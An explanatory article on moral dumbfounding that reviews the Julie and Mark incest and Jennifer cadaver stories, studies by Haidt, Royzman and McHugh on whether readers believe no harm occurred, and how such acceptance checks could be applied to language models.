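# Do language models accept that no harm occurs in harmless-taboo scenarios?

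## What is a harmless-taboo scenario, and what is an acceptance check?

A harmless-taboo scenario is a short story in which someone breaks a taboo, written so that nobody is harmed. Moral psychologists have presented such stories to volunteers since the early 1990s. In the best-known result, many volunteers condemn the act, run out of reasons when an interviewer presses them, and still condemn it. Psychologists named this reaction moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

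The significance of the result depends on whether readers believe the story's assurances that no harm occurs. A reader who expects the characters to suffer for what they did has a reason to condemn them, even if she never mentions that expectation. An acceptance check tests whether the respondent believes the assurances. Researchers can also give these stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a model's answer condemns the characters, it is likewise unclear whether the model accepted the assurances.

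### The two classic stories

Most of the debate concerns two stories that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy used in 2000. In one, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once while travelling together in France. In the other, Jennifer, a research assistant in a medical school's pathology lab, takes home a piece of flesh from a donated cadaver and eats it. McHugh (2018) reprints both stories in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*.

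A stipulation is something the reader must take as true of a case because its author says so. The central stipulation in both stories is that the act harms nobody. Both stories convey this without stating it outright, through provisos, which are details that each rule out (or try to rule out) one kind of harm.

| Story | Proviso | Harm it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark | She takes birth control pills and he uses a condom | Pregnancy, and a child with a genetic disorder |
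| Julie and Mark | They decide on it together and both enjoy it | Coercion, or distress at the time |
| Julie and Mark | They decide not to do it again | Whatever a continuing sexual relationship might bring |
| Julie and Mark | They keep the night a secret | Distress to their family, and scandal |
| Julie and Mark | The secret makes them feel closer | Damage to their relationship |
| Jennifer | The donor gave the body to science | A wrong against the dead person's wishes |
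| Jennifer | The lab will discard the body the next day | A loss to teaching or research |
| Jennifer | The person died recently of a heart attack, and she cooks the meat thoroughly | Disease |

Haidt himself made some of these pairings. In an interview with The Believer, he named genetic abnormalities and damage to the relationship as the most common objections, and answered them with the two forms of birth control and the shared secret. The other pairings are the natural reading of the text. A few details have no bearing on harm. For example, Jennifer is a vegetarian on moral grounds and thinks it irrational to waste edible meat, which gives her a motive. McHugh apparently thought at least one proviso needed strengthening, because he also wrote a revised Jennifer story in which the donors gave their bodies for the researchers' general use.

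### The interviews of 2000

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students, of whom McHugh counts 30 in the final sample. The students heard the two taboo stories and, for comparison, the Heinz dilemma, an older test case in which a man steals an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Because the Heinz dilemma involves competing interests and obvious harm, people should find it easier to argue for their answer about it than about the taboo stories.

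*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) describes the procedure from the original manuscript, in which the interviewer played devil's advocate. When a student called the act wrong, the interviewer mainly replied that no harm had been done and that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. If the student raised a particular danger, the interviewer could point to the proviso that dealt with it.

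At first, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable. By the end of the session 32% did, an increase of about four people. The students also admitted to having no reasons, or gave unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong", more often for the taboo stories than for the Heinz story.

The remaining 68% is the share of students who did not come round to approval. Royzman and colleagues take it as the rate of dumbfounding that these figures suggest, but it is better read as an upper limit, because some of these students may have stated reasons and stood by them. As McHugh points out, the original authors never reported how many students they classed as dumbfounded, or which response counted as dumbfounding.

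The study has never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It circulates as a manuscript and as a Lund University report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). That is weak support for such an influential finding, though McHugh's later experiments did produce dumbfounded responses in the laboratory.

### What Haidt took the interviews to show

From the 1960s, largely through the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading psychological accounts of moral judgement were rationalist. They held that people reach a verdict by reasoning about harm, rights and fairness. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) used the Julie and Mark story to argue that the verdict comes before the reasoning. On this account, the reader feels a flash of revulsion and is immediately convinced that the act is wrong. The reader starts reasoning only when somebody asks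 for a justification, and then argues like a lawyer defending a client. Refuting these arguments doesn't change the reader's conviction, because it never depended on them.

Haidt called this the social intuitionist model. "Intuitionist" refers to the quick, automatic evaluation that comes first. "Social" refers to his view that people reason about morals mainly to influence one another. The model describes how people judge, not how they should, and Haidt allowed that reasoning occasionally produces a judgement. He presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact.

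On this reading, the harms that students mentioned early in the interview were failed attempts at justification. They brought up inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. They also suggested that the siblings would be hurt, although the story made clear that they were not. Haidt treats both objections as slips that the text corrects, but a student who understood the story and did not believe it would also have said that the siblings would be hurt.

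Haidt did have some evidence about belief from other stories. In 1993 he, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually still called the acts wrong. That is close to an acceptance check, and it supports Haidt's view for those stories. It is weaker evidence about the brother and sister, because they have a future relationship that the act could spoil. A reader can also agree that there was no realised harm (harm that happens in the story or after it) and still object to the risk of harm (the chance of harm at the time of the act).

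### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the inference from the interviews runs like this:

1. The act in the story is harmless.
2. The respondent knows that it is harmless.
3. The respondent still condemns the act and can give no reason for doing so.
4. So the respondent's verdict does not rest on reasons.

(The verdict is the respondent's answer on whether the act was wrong or acceptable.)

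A writer can make premise 1 true by stipulating it in the story, and an interviewer can observe, at least in part, whether premise 3 is true. Premise 2 is a claim about the respondent's mind, so no wording of the story can guarantee it. The argument depends mostly on this premise. If a respondent wrongly thinks the siblings will end up estranged, she has a reason for her verdict. It may be a bad reason, since it conflicts with the stipulation, but step 4 would still be false of her.

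Royzman and colleagues illustrate the point with an example about tuna. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her officemate Bernie offers her a can without a dolphin-free label. He assures her that he has looked into it and that the can contains skipjack, which dolphins do not associate with. She still declines. Cassie is unreasonable only if she shares Bernie's factual beliefs and trusts his research. If she suspects that he is careless when he researches things online, her refusal makes sense, even if she is too polite to tell him why.

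An acceptance check tests premise 2. Royzman and colleagues used one, which they call a credulity check, in which readers rated how believable they found several of the assurances about Julie and Mark. It differs from a comprehension check because a respondent can accurately report that the siblings felt closer afterwards in the story and still doubt that any real siblings would.

An acceptance check also differs from the counterarguments that interviewers use, although the two can be worded alike. In McHugh's interviews, the prepared challenges included "do you accept that there was no risk of disease?" A student who answers yes may believe it, or may just be giving way to an interviewer who clearly expects a yes. Royzman and colleagues suspect that the same pressure affected the 2000 interviews. Once the interviewer has replied that no harm was done, a cooperative student will gather that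 harm is no longer an acceptable answer and stop mentioning it, though she may still doubt that the act was harmless.

The argument does not apply to a respondent who fails the check, because premise 2 is false of her. Passing the check does not establish the conclusion, because the argument also relies on an unstated no-harm-no-foul principle. This principle holds that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone is harmed as a result. A reader who thinks that siblings have a duty not to sleep together, whatever the consequences, can accept every proviso and still have a reason to think the act wrong. Even a clear case of dumbfounding supports only the conclusion that some moral intuitions do not result from reasoning from principles the person knows (Butterfill, 2021, *Lecture 03*).

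### Putting such a story to a language model

A language model takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment, the probability that it comes next. To produce an answer, the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text the researcher supplies is the prompt, which here would consist of the story and a question, such as whether it was wrong for Julie and Mark to have sex.

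Because of the random draw, the same prompt can yield "wrong" on one run and "acceptable" on the next. Researchers therefore run it many times (repeated sampling) and count the verdicts. If a model answers "wrong" with probability *p*, the share of "wrong" verdicts in *n* independent runs estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For example, 80 "wrong" verdicts in 100 runs give an estimate of 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

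Such a figure describes how strongly one model tends towards a verdict under one wording of the prompt. It is not directly comparable to the 20% and 32% from the interviews, which are percentages of different people. Running one model a hundred times is closer to asking a single respondent a hundred times, with her memory wiped in between.

Many current models also produce written reasoning, or a chain of thought: text that comes before the answer. It feeds into the verdict, because the model computes each new word from all the text so far. In symbols, with *x* for the prompt, *r* for a possible stretch of reasoning and *v* for the verdict,

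P(*v* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) · P(*v* | *x*, *r*),

where the sum runs over every *r* the model might write. If reasoning that dwells on the siblings' parents makes "wrong" more likely, then the more often the model writes such reasoning, the more often it condemns. The formula gives no assurance that the reasoning is complete. Between the prompt and each word lies a large numerical computation that the written text need not reflect, so a factor can move the verdict without ever appearing in words.

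Two stages of training shape the probabilities. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Then people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model further to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Both stages could lead a model to condemn incest. The pre-training text includes a great deal of writing in which people condemn it, often while describing the damage it does, and the people comparing answers may have preferred those that disapprove of it.

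### What a condemning verdict leaves open

A harm inference is a respondent's belief, not stated in the story, that the act did, will or could cause harm. For a model, "belief" can mean that the model treats harm as real or likely, either in its answers to other questions about the story or in the computation behind them. This sense of "belief" does not require consciousness.

Now imagine two models that each condemn Julie and Mark in 95 runs out of 100. The first takes every proviso at face value and condemns anyway, because its training has tied the word "incest" to the word "wrong". The second treats it as likely that the siblings will drift apart, and condemns for that reason. Call the two explanations R, for reasonless, and H, for harm inference. By Bayes' rule, a condemnation multiplies the odds of R against H by

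P(condemns | R) / P(condemns | H) = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1.

The odds stay the same, even after a thousand more runs, because more sampling gives a more precise estimate of how often the model condemns the act but no information about why. A third model might accept the provisos and condemn the act for a reason unrelated to harm, such as a duty between siblings, and its verdicts would look the same.

A model's failure to mention harm is also weak evidence that it accepts the provisos. If the prompt calls for a one-word verdict, the model gives no reason because the prompt leaves no room for one. If the model is asked "why?" afterwards, it computes its explanation from a text that already contains the verdict, so, like Haidt's lawyer, it may cite a harm that played no part in reaching that verdict. Replying that no harm was done, as the interviewer did in 2000, makes the model less likely to mention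 harm, but the model may still infer it. To learn whether a model accepts the provisos, a researcher has to ask about them in a way that keeps the verdict from influencing the answer.

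## Did human readers believe that no harm was done?

Most readers did not believe that no harm was done, at least in the story of Julie and Mark. The best evidence comes from three small studies in which Royzman and colleagues gave the story to undergraduates. Most students accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but few accepted that having sex would do no harm. It is less clear whether this disbelief explains why so many students condemned the act, and psychologists who defend moral dumbfounding argue that often it does not.

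### What students believed before anyone argued with them

In Study 1, 24 students in a social psychology seminar read the story during a class break. Royzman and colleagues left out the usual question about whether the act was OK, so the students rated the assurances without first stating a verdict, though they may well have formed one silently. The scale ran from 0 ("not believable at all") to 100 ("100 percent believable").

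| How believable is it that Julie and Mark… | Mean rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| will keep what happened a secret? | 83 | 72 to 94 |
| will never have sex with each other again? | 37 | 26 to 48 |
| will suffer no damage to their relationship, or to how they later feel about each other? | 24.75 | 12 to 38 |
| will bring no bad consequences on themselves or those close to them? | 20 | 9 to 31 |

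All four means differ significantly from 50, the point of uncertainty, so the students leaned towards disbelief on the last three questions. No student believed every assurance. Each rated at least one at 40 or lower, and 16 of the 24 rated at least one at 10 or lower.

For a fifth question, students rated what effect the sex would have on the siblings' lives in the real world and how confident they were, on a single scale from −100 (certainly bad) to +100 (certainly good). The mean was −68. This question always came last because Royzman and colleagues worried that asking it earlier would lower the other ratings. Students who expected worse effects in the real world also found the assurances harder to believe (the correlation was 0.44 for the relationship and 0.63 for the consequences).

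That pattern fits the paper's explanation that readers bring what they know about the world to a story and can't easily set it aside when asked. In a 1980 experiment that the paper cites, Anderson, Lepper and Ross showed people invented cases suggesting that a taste for risk makes someone a better or a worse firefighter, and then told them that the evidence was worthless. People still judged much as if the link were real.

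The word "believable" is somewhat ambiguous, though. A student who rates the unharmed relationship at 20 may accept that Julie and Mark's relationship was unharmed but think this would rarely be true of real siblings. The questions began "given the facts of the story", which should discourage that reading but may not prevent it. In the later studies, students answered yes or no to whether they were "able to believe" an assurance, which is closer to asking whether they accept it.

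None of the three studies checked whether readers believed what the story says about contraception. In earlier work by the same group, students mostly treated pregnancy as a side issue and the relationship as the real danger. The results therefore concern the siblings' future, and a reader who doubts that part of the story may still believe the part about contraception.

### How an interview can remove reasons that people still hold

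Haidt could reply that the interviewer's counterarguments were there to clear up any disbelief on a first reading, and that his students stopped mentioning harm because the counterarguments had worked. Study 2 was designed to test this explanation.

An interviewer saw 28 students one at a time and read them the story, with an added line that the siblings had no regrets. Students who called the act "not OK" then gave their reasons with the help of a booklet. It listed five:

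1. It will harm the siblings emotionally or psychologically.
2. It will harm those close to them.
3. It could have harmed the siblings emotionally or psychologically.
4. It could have harmed those close to them.
5. Inbreeding is dangerous.

Students could choose as many reasons as they liked and add their own. If none fitted, they could choose a sixth option, which began "I don't have a strong reason at this point" and then said that the act just felt wrong.

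The interviewer then read out a prepared statement that covered the siblings' consent, their two forms of birth control, their privacy and their lack of regret, and concluded that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". The interviewer asked for the verdict again, and then asked for the reasons again with a reminder that no harm had occurred or would occur. The student did not reach the acceptance check until the last page of the booklet. It had one question about the relationship and one about bad consequences for anyone.

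Of the 28 students, 21 disapproved. Two of them chose the sixth option immediately and never heard the counterargument. The other 19 heard it, and none changed their verdict. But the average number of reasons listed by the disapproving students fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 13 more students chose the sixth option, bringing the total to 15. Some frowned or said it was all confusing, reactions that Haidt and his co-authors had treated as signs of dumbfounding.

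All 21 students had stopped offering harm as a reason, yet on the last page all of them said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the procedure hardly affected students' beliefs but greatly changed what they were willing to express.

The students also gave up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Ten of them had added a reason of their own, which was always that the act broke a moral norm. Six of the ten had begun with a bare declaration such as "it's immoral", but explained it as an appeal to a rule when the interviewer asked them to say more. The absence of harm doesn't refute a rule against incest, yet seven of the ten later said that they had no strong reason. Reasons about what *could* have happened also fell, from 0.95 per student to 0.14, although an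 act that turns out well can still have been risky.

Why would people withdraw reasons that they still hold? At the end, the interviewer pointed out the contradiction to the 17 students whose answers most clearly showed it. All of them agreed that they should not have dropped their harm-based reasons. Most said that they had felt pressured, or had understood that they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred or would occur. Six could not account for it. (The paper counts these six out of 19, though only 17 students qualified for the question, so the exact share who reported pressure is uncertain.)

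Ordinary conversational habits could produce this result. As in the interviews of 2000, a cooperative student will take the second request for reasons to mean "reasons other than harm". Because the interviewer has talked only about harm, the student may also conclude that he doesn't want answers like "there is a rule against it". The sixth option is then the polite choice. Royzman and colleagues compare the result to a false confession, obtained by a psychologist instead of a detective.

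The students' explanations deserve some caution, because the students gave them to someone who had just caught them in a contradiction, and "I thought I had to" is a face-saving thing to say. Their answers to the acceptance check don't have this problem, because they gave those before anybody mentioned a contradiction.

The menu of reasons is a bigger weakness. A student who would have thought of no reasons on her own could tick two because they looked sensible, and reasons picked from a list are easy to give up. The drop from 2.04 to 0.28 may therefore exaggerate how many reasons the students really had. Royzman and colleagues admit that the menu made Study 2 a less direct replication, but they wanted to count exactly how many reasons were dropped. The sixth option is also mild, since someone with a weak reason could honestly say that she had no strong one. Finally, the interviewer used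 only one story. Running the same script on the Heinz dilemma would have shown whether people also drop their reasons when the harm is obvious.

### From 53 students to one

If the interview can't separate people who lack reasons from people who have stopped giving them, researchers need another way to count the dumbfounded, and Study 3 used a filter. Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. In the first survey, the students read the story, gave a verdict and said why. Of the 53, 36 (about 68%) said the act was not OK.

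Students took the second survey four weeks later, a gap meant to discourage them from tailoring their beliefs to a verdict they had just given. They first chose between two general statements about breaking an established moral norm for fun, the no-harm-no-foul principle and the statement that such an act is inherently wrong even if nobody is harmed. They then reread the story and answered the same two belief questions as in Study 2. To count as having no reason to condemn, a student had to choose the no-harm-no-foul principle and answer "yes, I am able to believe this" to both questions.

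- **53 to 14.** The filter removed 39 students because each had at least one possible reason to condemn the act. Some 60% of the full sample did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed, 68% did not believe that there would be no bad consequences, and 42% thought that breaking a norm is inherently wrong. Many students fell into more than one of these groups.
- **14 to 4.** Ten of the remaining students had said that the act was OK, so they had no condemnation to justify.
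- **4 to 3.** An interviewer then met the last four and went through their answers with them. One man explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. He did not disapprove himself.
- **3 to 1.** Two women agreed that their answers conflicted. One changed her verdict. The other kept her verdict and gave up the no-harm-no-foul principle, which left her with a norm-based reason. The remaining man also saw the conflict, but he would not or could not change any of his answers.

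Only this last man fits the definition of moral dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues report that one student in 53 (1.9%) is not significantly different from none in 53 (*p* = 0.32).

That test has little power. With one case among 53 people, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from just above zero to about 10%. The rate also depends on the denominator. Of the 14 students who believed both assurances and held the no-harm-no-foul principle, four (29%) condemned the act at first, and only one still condemned it and still held the principle after the interview. That one student is 2% of all 53 people but 7% of the 14 who could have been dumbfounded, though 14 people are too few to give a reliable rate.

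Study 3 is more informative about the link between belief and verdict. Students who doubted in the second survey that the relationship would survive were much more likely to have condemned the act four weeks earlier (a correlation of 0.60). Disgust at the story also predicted condemnation, but not significantly once the analysis controlled for belief about the relationship. In a larger analysis that also included general moral principle, sex and political orientation, only political orientation and belief about the relationship were significant. The estimated effect, a 45-fold difference in the odds of condemning, is unreliable because the analysis fitted six predictors to a sample in which only 17 people had approved of the act.

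Students might also have claimed disbelief just to make their verdicts look consistent. So Royzman and colleagues measured how much each student valued consistency and how much each wanted to make a good impression. Neither trait was significantly related to what students believed about the relationship. The impression scale was not very reliable, so this is only mild evidence that the disbelief was sincere.

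### How far the three studies can be trusted

The samples were small and consisted entirely of undergraduates, mostly around 20 years old. Royzman and colleagues call for larger and more varied samples. They also ran the acceptance check on only one story, so their results don't show whether readers believe that Jennifer's meal harmed nobody.

Readers probably don't disbelieve every harmless-taboo scenario. Royzman and colleagues separately asked 26 students about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. Only 27% called it morally wrong, and those who did not object mainly said nobody was harmed. The woman acts alone and the flag is an object, so readers have no relationship to worry about.

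The timing in Study 3 has a drawback as well as a benefit. The belief a student reported in week four may differ from the one she held when she gave her verdict in week one. She may have condemned the act at once and only wondered about the siblings' future when the second survey asked about it. She may also have remembered condemning them and reread the story with that verdict in mind.

This raises the possibility that readers doubted the act was harmless because they disapproved of it. Royzman and colleagues concede that people who see an act as wrong tend to infer quickly that it does harm, and that this may have happened in Study 2. They answer that people who sincerely expect harm have a reason to condemn the act, wherever the expectation came from. This is a good answer to the claim that such people lack reasons, but it doesn't show that they condemned the act *because* they expected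 harm. Study 1 helps only slightly. Its students gave no verdict on the act, but they could still have disapproved of it while reading.

Seven students in Study 2 did not disapprove of the act. Six of them believed that the relationship would be unharmed. But five of the seven did not accept that there would be no bad consequences, so they had a reason to disapprove and still found the act acceptable. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives very strong evidence that verdicts were associated with beliefs about the relationship (*p* ≈ 0.0005), but the association with beliefs about consequences is doubtful (*p* ≈ 0.06). A reader who expects even one awkward family dinner should answer "no" to the consequences question, so that answer is weak evidence of a serious objection.

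### The reply from defenders of dumbfounding

McHugh and his colleagues have done most of the experimental work in defence of moral dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they interviewed people about four stories and then moved the procedure to a computer. In the interviews, people admitted to having no reason in 17% of responses and made unsupported declarations in 9%. On the computer, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason. Including unsupported declarations in the written answers raised these figures to 32% and 24%. These rates are far below the 68% suggested by the interviews of 2000, but well above one in 53.

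Their main objection to the filter is that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John agrees and adds that a surfing competition will have filled the place anyway. Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!", though the crowd played no part in his decision. Similarly, a student may agree that the siblings' relationship will suffer without having condemned them for that reason.

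McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested this in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) with 723 people across three studies, most of them recruited online. Participants first chose between the two statements about breaking norms. They then read the story of Julie and Mark, rated the act, and explained their rating in their own words. After a series of counterarguments, they saw the "critical slide", which stated that the siblings' behaviour had harmed nobody and asked how it could be wrong. Participants could answer that there was nothing wrong, that "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted the second answer as dumbfounded. The acceptance check came near the end.

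The researchers then compared different rules for deciding who has a reason. The strict rule, taken from Study 3 above, excludes anyone who fails the acceptance check or says that breaking norms is inherently wrong. A looser rule excludes these people only if they also mentioned that kind of reason in their own words. The loosest rule excludes them only if they also apply the harm principle consistently, by objecting to boxing, contact sports, and risky activities in general.

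| People who chose "wrong but I can't think of a reason" | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Left after the strict rule | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Left after the looser rule | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| Left after the loosest rule | not used | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

The strict rule again excludes nearly everyone. In the largest study it leaves nine people, or 1.8% of the sample, which is almost the same share as one in 53, but nine cases are much harder to dismiss as an oddity. These people said they believed both assurances, chose the no-harm-no-foul principle, and still called the act wrong while admitting they could think of no reason. Nobody interviewed them afterwards, so some might have changed an answer, as the two women did. Still, this is reasonable evidence that dumbfounding exists and is rare.

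McHugh and colleagues think the strict rule excludes far too many people. It removed 12 of the 22 participants in Study 1 who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 20 of 36 in Study 2 and 66 of 125 in Study 3. The rule counted these people as having a reason to condemn the act, even though they did not condemn it. The looser rule removed only one, three and seven. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the research to samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. It cites this reduction in "false exclusions" as proof that the looser rules are more accurate.

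The argument is partly right. Many people expect some harm and don't mind the act, including five of the seven students who approved of it in the earlier Study 2, so expecting harm can't be enough to explain a condemnation. But the rate of false exclusions is a bad measure of accuracy, because a rule that excluded nobody would have none. People who see nothing wrong with the act can't be dumbfounded, so excluding them never changes the number of dumbfounded people. A rule based on what people wrote was also very unlikely to exclude them, because they were explaining why the act was acceptable and had little reason to mention harm. The more important number is how many people the looser rules fail to exclude even though they condemned the act because they expected harm, and these studies don't measure it.

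The sports test is the least convincing part. McHugh and colleagues take the harm principle to mean that it is wrong for two people to do something that may lead to harm. Hardly anyone believes that, and only one of the 111 participants in Study 2 applied it consistently. A person can accept boxing and still think that a brother and sister should not risk their relationship. The researchers acknowledge that people may hold narrower harm principles of this kind. So the loosest rule excludes almost no one for expecting harm, and the 69 people it counts, out of 345, can include many who told the researchers that they did not believe the story's assurances.

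Both sides have a fair point about conversational pressure. McHugh and colleagues note that some people chose the dumbfounded answer even in an online survey, with no interviewer to please. But the critical slide opens with the statement that nobody was harmed, and a reader can take that as a hint about which answers are welcome. What people wrote before the counterarguments is better evidence, because nothing had yet discouraged them from mentioning harm, but a participant who types one line has not necessarily listed everything she believes.

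Their complaint about the final interviews in Study 3 of Royzman and colleagues is stronger. Before those interviews, four of the 53 people remained after the filter, which by the same statistical test is significantly more than none (*p* = 0.041). The number fell to one only after an interviewer pointed out the inconsistencies and invited revisions, which is a kind of social pressure. The two women who changed an answer may have done so to appear consistent. That explanation is less likely for the man who said he had only been describing society's view.

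Distraction may also keep people from thinking of a reason. *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which some participants had to hold a pattern or a string of characters in memory while they judged Julie and Mark. In one experiment, 17 of 68 people with a memory task chose "wrong but I can't think of a reason", compared with 5 of 61 without one. In another, the memory task made people more likely to say that nothing was wrong, and the remaining two showed no reliable effect. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that some people who can't think of a reason in the moment would find one if they were less distracted.

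The rate of dumbfounding depends heavily on which participants the researchers count. In the largest sample, 84 people believed both assurances and held the no-harm-no-foul principle, and 9 of them (about 11%) were dumbfounded.

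## Which harms can a reader infer without contradicting the story?

A reader can infer many harms without contradicting the story of Julie and Mark, because it never states that nobody was harmed. It mentions contraception, secrecy, enjoyment and closeness, and the reader has to conclude from these that the sex was harmless. A reader who expects the siblings to regret it ten years later is departing from what Haidt and his co-authors intended, but she isn't contradicting anything in the text. Even if the story said that no harm ever resulted, she could still object that the siblings took a bad risk.

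### The text, clause by clause

The story's opening omits the siblings' ages, whether they grew up together, and whether one usually gives in to the other.

Julie and Mark then "decide that it would be interesting and fun" to have sex. They decide together, so a reader who thinks that Mark forced Julie contradicts the text. The story leaves open who suggested it and how readily the other agreed.

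Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well, "just to be safe". The story describes these precautions but never states that Julie did not become pregnant, although a pregnancy would be implausible. "Just to be safe" also implies that the siblings saw a danger.

They both enjoy it, but this describes only that night. They "decide not to do it again", but the story doesn't report whether they kept to that decision. They also keep the night as a "special secret", which makes them feel closer. This closeness is the nearest the text comes to denying harm, and it concerns only one kind of harm, to two people, over an unstated period. The story doesn't mention parents or future partners.

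Three descriptions of the story overstate how clearly it rules out harm. Haidt wrote in 2001 that it makes clear that no harm befell the siblings. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) describes the absence of harm as "explicitly stated", and the philosophy chapter *Critiquing Consensual Adult Incest* says the example "specifically" states it.

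In the second study by Royzman and colleagues, an interviewer's prepared counterargument included the explicit claims that there was "no risk of pregnancy" and that the siblings "never did it again". Both go further than the original story, which says only that the siblings took two precautions and decided not to do it again. The students in that study also heard an added line about having no regrets, which is not in the original either.

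In the version of the Jennifer story that Stanley and colleagues print, Jennifer cooked the meat thoroughly, "so there was no risk of disease". This rules out the risk of disease as well as disease itself. The story of Julie and Mark contains no similar statement.

### Denying the text, filling a gap, judging the risk

Suppose three readers object that the act was not harmless. Ana says Julie must have hated it. Ben says the siblings will be avoiding each other by age thirty. Cleo says the siblings had no way of knowing it would turn out well.

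Ana contradicts the story, in which both siblings enjoy themselves. Ben can accept every sentence and still expect harm later, because the story leaves open what happens after it ends. Cleo objects to the risk of harm at the time of the act, which doesn't depend on how the story ends.

A little notation shows why Ben and Cleo come apart. Let *T* be everything the text states, *K* what Julie and Mark knew when they made their decision, and *H* the claim that the act harms somebody. Ben thinks that P(*H* | *T*) is high. Cleo thinks that P(*H* | *K*) was high. Now add a new stipulation *N*, "no harm ever results". This gives

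P(*H* | *T*, *N*) = 0,

so if Ben goes on expecting harm, he is now denying the text, as Ana did from the start. P(*H* | *K*) stays where it was, because the siblings did not know *N* when they decided. If one pair of siblings in five would end up estranged after such a night (an invented figure), then this pair ran a one-in-five risk, even though the author assures us that they came through it unharmed.

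The author could answer Cleo only by stipulating something about the risk itself, for example that there was no chance of harm and that the siblings knew this. Readers would find such a situation hard to imagine, because real people are never in it.

Stanley and colleagues base their explanation of moral dumbfounding on objections like Cleo's, and they use a drunk driver as an example. People condemn someone who drives home drunk even if he arrives safely, because he could have killed somebody. Similarly, readers may accept that Julie and Mark were unharmed and still condemn them for the risk they took. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, reports a similar view from the philosopher Peter Railton, who holds that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship.

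Royzman and colleagues had already used the drink-driving comparison in 2015, so their list of reasons separated "it will harm them" from "it could have harmed them". Of the 21 students who disapproved, 12 chose "could have harmed" for the siblings and 10 chose "will harm". For people close to the siblings, the numbers were 8 and 5. The differences are too small to rank the two kinds of reason, but the counts show that many students were considering risk before the interviewer argued with them. He replied only to the "will harm" reasons.

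Stanley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with drunk driving. Driving sober to the grocery store also puts other people at some risk that walking would not, and nobody condemns it. They leave open where the line should fall. In *The Ethics of Incest*, Sebo (2006) raises a related objection to two popular arguments against incest, that it may produce a child with a genetic disorder and that it undermines the family. He contends that both arguments would require us to condemn a wide range of behaviour that we currently permit. For example, two siblings who start a business together also put their relationship at risk.

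A defender of the risk-based objection can reply that the size of the risk should be weighed against the reason for taking it. Julie and Mark's reason was that it would be interesting and fun. Whether that reply succeeds is an ethical question that an acceptance check doesn't need to settle, because a reader can sincerely hold the objection while believing everything in the story.

### Six kinds of inferred harm

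The table sorts the harms that readers and philosophers most often raise. The middle column compares each harm with the original text. The last column shows what happens if the author adds the sentence "no harm ever results", meaning no harm to anyone.

| Inferred harm, with an example | With the original text | After "no harm ever results" |
|---|---|---|
| **Pregnancy despite contraception:** "both methods failed" | Fills a gap, with some strain | Contradicted as a harmful outcome; the risk survives, though it was small |
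| **Later regret or damage to the relationship:** "they drift apart" | Fills a gap | Contradicted; the risk survives |
| **Discovery and harm to family:** "their mother finds out and is distraught" | Fills a gap, unless the reader takes the secret to be permanent | Contradicted; the risk survives |
| **Secrecy as a burden:** "hiding it torments them" | Contradicts the closeness if it starts at once; fills a gap if it comes later | Contradicted; the risk survives |
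| **Secrecy as a sign of wrongdoing:** "they hid it because they knew it was wrong" | Fills a gap | Survives, because it is not a claim about harm |
| **Doubtful consent:** "she went along with it to please him" | Fills a gap | Any resulting distress is contradicted; the objection to the consent survives |
| **Weakening a general rule:** "families depend on people not doing this" | Fills a gap | Any damage from this one act is contradicted; the case for having the rule survives |

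Secrecy may prevent scandal, but it takes up two rows because people can discover the secret and the siblings have to go on hiding it. Students in the studies by Royzman and colleagues imagined the siblings tormented by their secret, struggling to form romantic ties with other people, or facing "a crisis" later, all of which can happen after the story ends.

Consent is harder to classify. *Critiquing Consensual Adult Incest* describes an adult son who has sex with his father because he is afraid to reject him or feels a duty to do what his father asks. Nobody coerces him, but he might still feel degraded. This concern is strongest where one relative has authority over the other, so it applies less clearly to a brother and sister who are both at college. But a reader can imagine an older brother and a compliant younger sister without contradicting the story. The chapter also treats sex without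 valid consent as wrong in itself, apart from the harm it usually does. On that view, stipulating that no harm ever results doesn't answer the main objection.

The argument about a general rule does involve harm, though this is easy to miss. According to the chapter, families benefit when their members treat sex with one another as out of the question. The rule keeps sex from damaging their relationships and lets them be affectionate without anyone suspecting a sexual motive. One secret night would barely weaken the rule, but a reader who makes this argument is thinking about what would happen if people in general stopped following it. A stipulation about Julie and Mark doesn't address that harm.

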